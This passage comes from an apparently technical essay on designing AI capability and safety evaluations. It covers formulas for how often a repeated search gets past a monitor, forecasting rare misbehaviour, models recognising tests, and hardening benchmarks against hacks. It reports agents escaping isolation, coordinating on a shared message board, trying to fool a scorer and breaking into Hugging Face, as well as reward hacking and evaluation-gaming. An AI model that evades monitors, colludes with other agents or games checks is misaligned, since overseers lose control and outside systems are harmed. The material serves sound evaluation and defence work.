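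The rate also depends on which runs are in the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four and nothing else as severe, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the later scan added many runs that offered little opportunity for a break-in. Under 2% of the transcripts showed a possible sign of internet access.

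### Watched and unwatched repetition

The earlier formula for an attacker who risks being locked out of a network also applies to a model trying to get past its own monitors. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a monitor catches it. To succeed on attempt $k$, the model must first get through $k-1$ attempts in which neither happens. Adding up the chances for every $k$ gives

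$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-s-d)^{k-1}\,s=\frac{s}{s+d}$$

With $s = 0.001$ and $d = 0.05$, the chance of success is about 2%, and a larger budget can't raise it above that. One outcome or the other ends the search after about 20 attempts on average. If failed attempts have no consequences and nobody sees them, 1,000 attempts succeed about 63% of the time, as before.

The 2% figure depends on three assumptions: attempts are independent, no attempt both succeeds and gets caught, and the first detection ends the whole search. The table keeps $s$ at 0.001 and the average $d$ at 0.05 but changes the conditions.

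| Conditions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| First detection ends the search | 2% |
| In one setting in ten, the monitor never notices | 12% |
| Only one detection in ten leads to a shutdown | 17% |
| The search makes 500 more attempts before the shutdown | 41% |
| 100 separate runs, and a detection stops only its own run | 86% |
| Nobody watches, 1,000 attempts | 63% |

The second row shows what happens when attempts aren't independent. A monitor that catches 5% of attempts on average may catch none in some settings, and a persistent search eventually succeeds in those settings. Attempts are also not independent if information passes between them, since a method that worked in one attempt can then work in all the others.

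Allowing an attempt to both succeed and get caught barely changes the 2%, because successes are so rare. But it then matters whether the harm can still be undone after the attempt is caught. Changing a stolen password may be enough, but nobody can recall a file that is already public.

By the same formula, the method with the highest success rate per attempt may not be the most dangerous. Suppose another method succeeds half as often, with $s = 0.0005$, but gets caught only once in 1,000 attempts. Its overall chance of success is 33%, yet a test that ranked methods by $s$ alone would rank it below the first.

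An evaluator therefore has to measure $d$ as well as $s$, and a value of $d$ measured with one model may be too high for the next. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests indicate several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

Even a good estimate of $s$ can be impossible to get when the behavior is rare. An evaluation may use a thousand prompts, while a popular model receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast large-scale failures from a small test in which none occurred.

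Evaluators can estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behavior. A prompt that has drawn ten refusals in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that the elicitation probability exceeds for one prompt in $n$. It serves as a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts.

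When $n$ is much larger than the test, $Q(n)$ has to come from extrapolation. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line among the highest scores. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, then

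$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, which they convert back into a probability.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of $Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm rises from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. The line then predicts about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Someone who repeated that last prompt 100 times would have about an 81% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

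Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst prompt, across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so these large errors were mostly in forecasts of very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction.

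They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying options under 100,000 different system prompts. The average error in the forecast for the worst prompt was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had raised the probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A choice between two written options is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

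The study's forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude, and the small and large sets always came from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reported that similar forecasts were reliable when it used 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70%, but that extends the data by little more than a factor of two.

The method did worse on a harder test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real users' prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that an answer began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. They give two main reasons: the line of highest scores may curve upward beyond the range of the test, and the test may lack a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse,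 a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. Jones and colleagues had a single model write all the prompts for each substance from one instruction, so their sets were probably more uniform than real traffic. This may explain why they saw fewer underestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so evaluators also need measurements not used in training.

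### Ability under search and propensity in ordinary use

A forecast for typical prompts doesn't cover what someone could get by searching for the worst one. To test whether a model can evade oversight, an evaluator can instruct it to do so, try many prompts and keep the best attempt. The result is evidence of the model's ability to evade oversight, but not of its propensity to do so.

Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find behavior too rare to come up in practice, or miss behavior by looking in the wrong place. Whether the rare behavior is a false alarm depends on who will use the model. An attacker could still use a prompt that no ordinary user would write, and a loop that selects on a flawed score may reach the same behavior without anyone intending it.

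Testing how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use requires ordinary prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. For some of these kinds, OpenAI also had a conventional test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where such a test existed and the rate of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the conventional test did so seven times.

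The rate estimates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of the 20 kinds had estimates more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change. The method's largest error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. It predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved, and better engineering might remove them.

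The method was designed to detect new kinds of misbehavior that occur at least three times in 100,000 replies. An action that occurs once in a million replies would fall well below that threshold but still occur about 1,000 times in a billion replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also objects that the simulation loses resolution as events become rarer. The main results also exclude OpenAI's coding agent, although a long run with tools offers far more opportunities to evade oversight than a chat reply does.

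### When the model recognizes the test

Both kinds of evidence assume that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Let $q$ be the share of test runs that a model recognizes as tests, $p_1$ its rate of evasion in those runs, and $p_0$ its rate in the others. The test measures

$$q\,p_1+(1-q)\,p_0$$

Suppose a model evades oversight in 1% of the runs it takes to be real and never in a run it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.2%, a fifth of the rate in real use. A thousand runs will estimate the 0.2% roughly and a million very precisely, but more runs reduce only random error, not the bias caused by the model recognizing tests. If the model recognizes every test, the evaluator will see no evasion however many runs there are.

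Tests of ability have the same problem if the model holds back when it recognizes a test. Repeating the test helps if the model recognizes it in only some attempts, because the search can select an attempt in which the model didn't notice. But if an unrealistic file name gives away the test every time, the model holds back in every attempt, and selecting the best one doesn't help.

Models often recognize that they are being tested, and what they write is a poor guide to whether they have. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. The system card, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026),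 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't use the 43% to correct the other results.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. When UK researchers recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning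 mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated can harm them.

Making tests more realistic addresses the problem more directly than making them longer. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in conventional evaluations. Where no suitable conversations exist, an AI auditor usually has to invent the scenario and simulate the user and the tools.

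In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor write several versions of each action, revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and keep the version that looked most like real use. They then showed pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, to the model and asked it which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test about half the time.

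| Model under test | Picked the ordinary test | Picked the improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models could still usually tell the test from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to let the ordinary auditor explore more branches of each scenario, which uncovered more concerning behavior than the improved test did. But with Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch was picked only 18% of the time, compared with 28% for the improved method on the same scenarios. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the extra branches brought no clear gain in realism.

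### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a working software exploit, and their usual safeguards were switched off. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each meant to be isolated. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. Agents later reached the internet and used exposed credentials and previously unknown security flaws to get into Hugging Face.

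Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

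The accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret text that proves success, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the text and received full marks. They knew they were in an evaluation, but they still caused harm outside it.

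OpenAI attributes part of the behavior to the model's training, which emphasized persistence and collaboration. Its review of past training runs found that agents sometimes earned reward for getting around the limits of their environment, and that attempts to do so became more common during one run. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, because the independent investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. Wijk and colleagues did find that agents recognized the attack as unethical and out of scope but joined anyway.

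The tasks given to the models also mattered. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Wijk and colleagues likewise say that impossible tasks led to the search for ways to cheat. On a smaller scale, AISI saw a model try to reach the evaluation infrastructure from an outside service when a misconfigured task was impossible to solve.

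In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using the harness and instructions from its coding product, without changing the model, could reduce the rate at which the model compromised outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. But a hundredfold reduction could still leave the same expected number of incidents if people ran the agent a hundred times as often.

OpenAI reports that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Longer runs would include more cases even if the chance were the same in every hour, so this does not necessarily show that a long run makes a model more inclined to misbehave. Wijk and colleagues emphasize that large budgets allowed some agents to run for days and coordinate hundreds of others.

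A per-attempt rate from isolated agents would have been a poor forecast. If 20,000 agents were running, only 6% of them (1,200) were on the message board. But once one agent had shared a way into Hugging Face, more than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined the attack. The board let each agent build on what others had found, which made their attempts more like an evolutionary search. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

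Their account is limited mainly to July 7 to 13. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found errors in its work and expect that others remain.

Before the attack, on June 27, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage and a second alert in early July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and blocked the known weaknesses, then resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, the agents found another way through. The formula's $d$ was well above zero, but detection didn't end the search.

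## How to design and report an evaluation of model and search

An evaluator has to decide before the first run what to fix and what to record, because much of what goes unrecorded can't be recovered later. If OpenAI had reported only a model name and a success rate for the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, readers wouldn't have learned how many agents ran, for how long, or that they could leave messages for one another, all of which affected what the agents could do. The steps below are in the order an evaluator would take them.

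### Name the system and the actor

Whoever runs the evaluation first records the model version and its settings, the harness, the evaluator program, the selection rule and the budget. Changing any of these can change the result, so the result applies only to that combination. The selection rule is the easiest to forget, but it can determine whether the search returns a solution that exploits a loophole.

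The next step is to describe the actor whose abilities the test should cover, and to set the budget at what that actor could afford. A criminal group with $5,000 to spend on attempts that cost $2 each can make 2,500 of them. The description also determines what else the test should allow. Someone who can download the model can train it further and run it unmonitored, and someone who can install a copy of the target can use it to check every attempt. If the report doesn't describe an actor, the evaluator can defend a low budget as realistic or a high one as cautious, and readers can't judge either claim.

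The largest budget in the test should exceed the actor's, since prices may fall and harnesses may improve while the model is in use.

### Choose the unit of the budget

The budget of an evolutionary search is usually a number of proposals, the candidate programs that the model writes and the evaluator scores. A second paper by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, calculates how many tokens a proposal uses. It analyzes the logs of 600 runs, covering three strategies and five tasks, and compares the runs with programs that the same model wrote independently of one another, given the task description.

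| Method | Average tokens per program |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 4,100–6,000, depending on the task |
| OpenEvolve | 23,000 |
| EvoX | 27,000 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,900 |

Evolution uses more tokens per proposal than independent sampling because each prompt includes the program to improve and some earlier programs, which grow as the run goes on. A comparison at equal proposals therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens as independent sampling and, on one task, gave one evolutionary strategy 1.9 times as many as another. Counting model calls instead of proposals doesn't fix this, since calls differ in length and one proposal took 1.3 to 1.8 calls on average.

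Given the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task. In the other three, all on the task of spreading points in a triangle, its advantage was 23% to 28%.

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the search budget is counted, but their averages suggest that checking the programs mattered more. After they removed invalid transaction schedules, evolution's average lead was 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens. Before that check, AdaEvolve appeared to beat sampling fivefold on the transaction task because its best program skipped nearly all the transactions. With the check, its lead at equal tokens was 2%.

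The best unit depends on the comparison:

- Attempts work well within one harness, where they cost roughly the same, and pass@k needs them.
- Tokens are better for comparing different searches that use the same model.
- Money is better for comparing models with different prices, and for deciding what an actor could afford.
- Time matters when defenders might notice an attack or repair the flaw.

An evaluator who logs the tokens and time of every call, including retries, can calculate all of these later. The log should separate input from output tokens, because providers charge different prices for them. It should also include the cost of scoring, because an attacker who needs an AI judge has to pay for it. McFadyen and colleagues left out judge tokens, which is reasonable when comparing models.

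### Report a curve, with width and depth separate

A single score at a single budget can't serve readers who are worried about different actors. AISI instead plots performance over a range of token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high end of such a curve indicates what a well-resourced actor could do, and the low end indicates how accessible the ability is to people with few resources.

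The report should also say how the search divided each budget between width and depth. If the evaluator has logged $n$ separate runs, there is no need to repeat the experiment for every division. To estimate what $k$ runs would achieve with a total budget $B$, take each run's best score at the point where it had used $B/k$ tokens, and sort these scores from lowest, $y_{(1)}$, to highest, $y_{(n)}$. The expected best score among $k$ of the runs is

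$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,y_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the chance that the $i$-th lowest score is the best in a random set of $k$ runs. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula becomes the pass@k estimator. Oved and colleagues used this kind of calculation to find the best division at each budget. An evaluator who does the same should choose the division on practice tasks, because picking the best of many divisions on the final tasks slightly inflates the result.

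### Work out why a curve is flat

A performance curve that flattens as the token budget grows can mean that more compute doesn't help, or that the test kept the agents from using it. Suppose a test allows 10 million tokens per run but caps runs at 50 turns, and each turn takes about 20,000 tokens. Every run ends by about 1 million tokens, so the curve must be flat beyond that point, whatever the model can do.

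To catch this, the evaluator can plot the share of unsolved runs that are still going at each budget. In the example, that share drops to zero at about 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a call to the model reached their 90-minute time limit. But they also ended a run once a judge found three answers in a row equivalent, and counted it as a failure at every higher budget. Most of those models may have been stuck, but the flat part of such a curve is weaker evidence than a flat part from runs that continued.

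Transcripts also help evaluators classify failures. METR's (2024) guidelines on bringing out a model's full abilities separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Crashed tools, refusals and limits that end a run too early are spurious, and evaluators should fix them and rerun the task. A failure is real when it has no obvious fix, for example when the model keeps misunderstanding a difficult concept.

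A flat curve is fairly good evidence of a limit if most of the failed runs kept working until they ran out of tokens, raising the other caps changes nothing, and results also level off with a different harness. The evaluator should also show that the procedure can find an ability the model has. METR suggests trying it on a well-understood model, or on one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

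Sample size matters as well. If all five runs at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

Even a real plateau applies only to the search method that produced it. In the triangle task, Oved and colleagues found that the last doubling of independent samples improved the result by only 1.4%, but evolutionary search was already at least 23% ahead and still improving.

### Cross the models and the harnesses

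The evaluator should run each model in each harness several times, on the same tasks and with the same budgets. As the two-by-two example showed, testing a new model and a new harness separately can lead to a badly wrong prediction of how they perform together.

One of the models should be an older, already public one. If a new harness lets the older model do the dangerous task, withholding the new model won't prevent the harm, and the developer has learned something urgent about a model people already have.

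McFadyen and colleagues tested all their models in one harness. This allows a fair comparison within that harness, but it can't show whether a different harness would have helped one model much more than the others.

### Keep a held-out score, log everything and inspect the winners

The search should never receive the score that goes into the conclusion. In an exploit test, the held-out check could be a fresh copy of the server with different passwords, addresses and secret text. AIDE²'s private scores show why withholding the score helps, but also the limit of doing so. Once a loop uses a score to choose harnesses, that score is no longer held out for those harnesses, and the evaluator needs another set of tasks. METR recommends developing the agent on one set of tasks and testing it on another, and treats a much higher score on the first as a sign of overfitting.

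The log should contain every candidate, not just the winner, with its code, its parents, its score, its cost and the reason it stopped. In one transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, so if the winner had been deleted, another program with that exploit would have ranked first. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if its score would beat the best valid score so far, which took about six checks per run instead of 200. If the search had recorded how many transactions each program scheduled, they wouldn't have had to re-run any.

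Rerunning a program doesn't catch every exploit. In the data-transfer task, some programs gave the simulator false details about the network links, which it used to calculate the cost, so rerunning them produced the same wrong answer. Oved and colleagues found the problem only by comparing the plans with the real network. One of these programs had been EvoX's best result on a task where their earlier paper reported no exploit.

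A person should read the winning attempts and check whether each one did what the task was meant to test. They should also read a sample of the failures, because the evaluator program may have rejected working solutions.

Inspection gives the evaluator a chance to explain away bad news. METR warns against using discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score, and rejecting false passes always lowers it. The evaluator should write the rules for rejection in advance, publish the number of passes before and after inspection, and repeat the test with the loophole closed.

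### Harden the evaluator

It is better to find a benchmark's loopholes before running the search. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common such loopholes are. They gave three frontier models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work on the command line, and told the models to pass each task without solving it. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%, without being able to see the scoring code.

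An AI judge decided which passes were hacks. People checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no mistakes. The 16% measures what models can do when someone asks them to cheat, so it doesn't show how often they would cheat without being asked.

In one task, agents had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display software, or by replacing the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. A fix that blocks one of these tricks leaves the other two open.

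The paper's method repeats the repair with three roles:

1. A **hacker** gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a **fixer** changes the scoring code to block the trick.
3. A **solver** then does the task honestly. If the new scoring code rejects the honest solution, the system undoes the change.

The cycle stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails three times in a row. The hacker can read the scoring code, which makes rare tricks easier to find. One task scored a program by how much faster it ran than a reference program. One hacker made the reference program do useless work before each measurement and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick. Fixers can also share repairs between tasks that use the same scoring system.

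Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the results with stronger models that couldn't see the scoring code.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
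| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench tasks all use the same scoring code, so one good set of repairs protects all of them, and the final attacks covered only one task. The Terminal Bench results cover 77 tasks with more varied tests, which is closer to what most evaluators face. On those tasks, more than a third of the attacks using known exploits still worked.

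The paper describes a finished task as robust only against the current hacker. Three failed attempts are weak evidence that the task has no loopholes, since a hacker that finds a loophole in 10% of attempts will miss it three times in a row 73% of the time. The hacker will almost always miss a loophole that turns up once in 1,000 attempts, but a search with thousands of attempts will probably find it.

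Suppose an evaluator wants to make 10,000 attempts with less than a 10% chance of finding a loophole. Fewer than about one in 100,000 attempts can then find one, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 attempts that find none. A model that is trying to cheat should find loopholes faster than an ordinary search does, so testing with one may take fewer attempts, but nobody knows how many fewer. Hardening can therefore reduce the number of false winners a person has to read, but someone still has to read the winners.

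The method also has a weakness that matters for dangerous-capability tests. It excludes tasks that the solver can't do in four attempts, and loopholes do the most damage on those tasks. An evaluator can use a known solution in place of the solver, as Zhong and colleagues did for KernelBench. But there the fixer blocked a legitimate way of compiling programs, and nothing caught the mistake because the known solution didn't compile programs that way. In a safety test, such a mistake would make the model look less capable than it is.

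### An invented report

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can write an exploit that takes control of a practice server. The model runs without safeguards in a free, widely used harness. The evaluator program passes an attempt if it submits a secret text from the server, and the selection rule keeps every pass. Attempts are independent and cost $2 each, and a specialist inspects each pass for $100. The actor is a criminal group with $5,000 and its own copy of the server software.

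| Attempts | Raw passes | Passes after inspection | Cost | What the row supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $2 | Almost nothing, since the success rate could be as high as 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | $300 | The success rate is probably below 3% |
| 10,000 | 23 | 4 | $22,300 | This model and search can write the exploit, probably once in 1,000 to 9,000 attempts |

The rows come from one log, so the first 100 attempts are part of the 10,000. The specialist rejected 19 passes because the agents had read the secret text from a backup file left on the server by mistake. Counting those passes would have made the model's apparent success rate nearly six times as high and reduced the apparent cost of attempts per exploit from $5,000 to $870.

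An evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts could truthfully report finding no working exploits, but would be wrong to conclude that the model can't write one. The true success rate could still be just under 3%, which would give the criminal group dozens of exploits from its 2,500 attempts.

Applied to all 10,000 attempts, the pass@k estimator gives the group about a 68% chance of at least one exploit. That estimate depends on only four successes, so the true chance could be anywhere from 24% to 92%. For $k = 10{,}000$ the estimator gives 100% only because the log contains a success. If the true chance is 24%, a new set of 10,000 attempts would contain at least one exploit about two times in three.

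The table covers only independent attempts, so evaluators should either test a search that builds on partial successes or state that the report's figures don't apply to such a search.

### What the current rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the most specific requirements. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing, and the chapter lists test-time compute, scaffolding and tools among the things to adapt. It also requires enough compute for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". The chapter applies to models, not whole systems, but it says the assessment should include the software around the model and the compute available when it runs, as far as these can reasonably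 be foreseen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that tests should use the "best presently-available scaffolds" and the most capable settings. It calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", but doesn't mention repeated attempts or set a token budget. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the April 2025 framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to a new model in August.

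Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, says the company will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it can assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. This is a weaker promise than OpenAI's, though it explicitly mentions inference compute. The framework also acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than the company does.

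Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, promises significant effort to investigate risks, for example through capability evaluations, but its rules don't mention harnesses, repeated attempts or budgets. Earlier versions were more specific. The 2024 version required tests to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Anthropic's policy page still includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N", though the company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low (Anthropic, 2026). The company's actual tests may go further than the current policy requires.

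In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks for the "best available scaffolding + tooling" and suggests using more compute to choose better actions. It also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and recommends having another team try. METR calls its advice informed guesses, and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines.

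| Text | Harnesses | Repeated attempts | Larger budgets | Does a better search method trigger retesting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Required | Compute for parallel runs and re-runs required | Adapting test-time compute given as an example | Yes, if it seriously weakens the safety argument |
| OpenAI | Best available | Not mentioned | Most capable settings, no figure | "As needed" |
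| Google DeepMind | An aim | Not mentioned | An aim | Not by itself |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not by itself |
| METR | Best available | Not mentioned | Suggested | No rule, but another team should try to do better |

The last column matters because a model can become more dangerous without changing, as happened with EvoHunt's written playbook. The EU chapter requires developers to update their report when they have reason to think their argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. Its examples include new tools and an "increase in inference compute", and the playbook could well count too. The chapter also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

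OpenAI's framework covers new agent systems that substantially advance the frontier, so a powerful harness built by OpenAI could require a new assessment. OpenAI promises to monitor the field for methods that outsiders invent and to reassess as necessary.

Google DeepMind's formal trigger for a new assessment is a new version of the model with "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". It may test more often if progress makes its safety buffer look too small. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and an extra analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model. A playbook for an existing model would not meet either company's trigger. Anthropic's 2024 policy came closer to covering one, since it required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

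METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven company policies that cover elicitation and nine that cover how often to test. It includes Anthropic's policy among the seven, which fits earlier versions of that policy better than the current one.

A developer could sensibly decide when to repeat an evaluation based on its argument for releasing the model. If it says the model is safe because an exploit costs about $5,000, any method that makes exploits much cheaper should lead to a new test. The developer can keep a small set of difficult tasks for trying out promising new harnesses, and repeat the full evaluation if the cost per success falls by more than the safety margin allows.

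Evaluators also have to report enough for outsiders to check the results. The EU chapter requires at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. In the invented report, five random attempts would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 23 passes. The chapter also requires any attempts that materially affect the understanding of the risk, and developers should take this to include all the winners, real and false.

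### Objections

The test has to establish what a stated actor could probably do with a stated budget. That budget gives the search a stopping point, which it otherwise lacks because an evaluator who gets no success in 10,000 attempts can always make 10,000 more. Readers can use the curve to consider other actors. This works badly for governments, which may be able to spend far more than any evaluator, and extrapolating from smaller budgets helps only if the attempts are independent. For such actors, a developer has to base its safety argument on its safeguards and on keeping the model from being stolen, rather than on a search that found nothing.

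A more practical problem is the amount of compute required. In the study by Oved and colleagues, one strategy on one task used 194 million tokens on average, and a crossed design repeats such runs for every combination of model and harness. Evaluators can save some compute by taking results for smaller budgets from the log of a larger run. They can also stop once they find a working exploit well within the actor's budget, unless the decision depends on exactly how much compute it takes to find one. Under the EU chapter, they can also run lighter tests during development, and scrutiny should be in proportion to the risk.

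These savings help least when the evaluator finds nothing, which is the result a developer hopes to report. Showing with 95% confidence that a success rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success. At $2 per attempt, that costs $60,000 for one task with one model and one harness. A developer that can't pay for this can still release a report, but should state the weaker conclusion supported by the number of attempts it can afford.

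Frequent testing can also make tests less thorough. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. It moved to six months in 2024. In the same revision, it dropped a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, because it thought specific methods would go out of date. That concern is fair for fixed methods, but a fixed share of resources can go to whatever method is current.

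The remaining objection is that strong elicitation overstates ordinary risk. Few users will make 10,000 attempts at a task, and a developer that withholds a model because of four successes also withholds it from people who would use it to repair software. METR (2024) designed its example protocol to avoid being "overly conservative", and its elicitation guidelines aim for what moderate effort could achieve, not the most that anyone could achieve.

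Reporting the whole curve partly addresses this, because it shows the result for one attempt alongside the result for 10,000. The EU chapter also requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. But even the low end of the curve doesn't measure ordinary risk, because the evaluator has switched off the safeguards and told the model to attack something. Estimating ordinary risk requires separate tests on ordinary requests. When anyone can download the model, the typical user may matter less than the most determined one, because a single group that makes the 10,000 attempts can share the exploit with everyone else.
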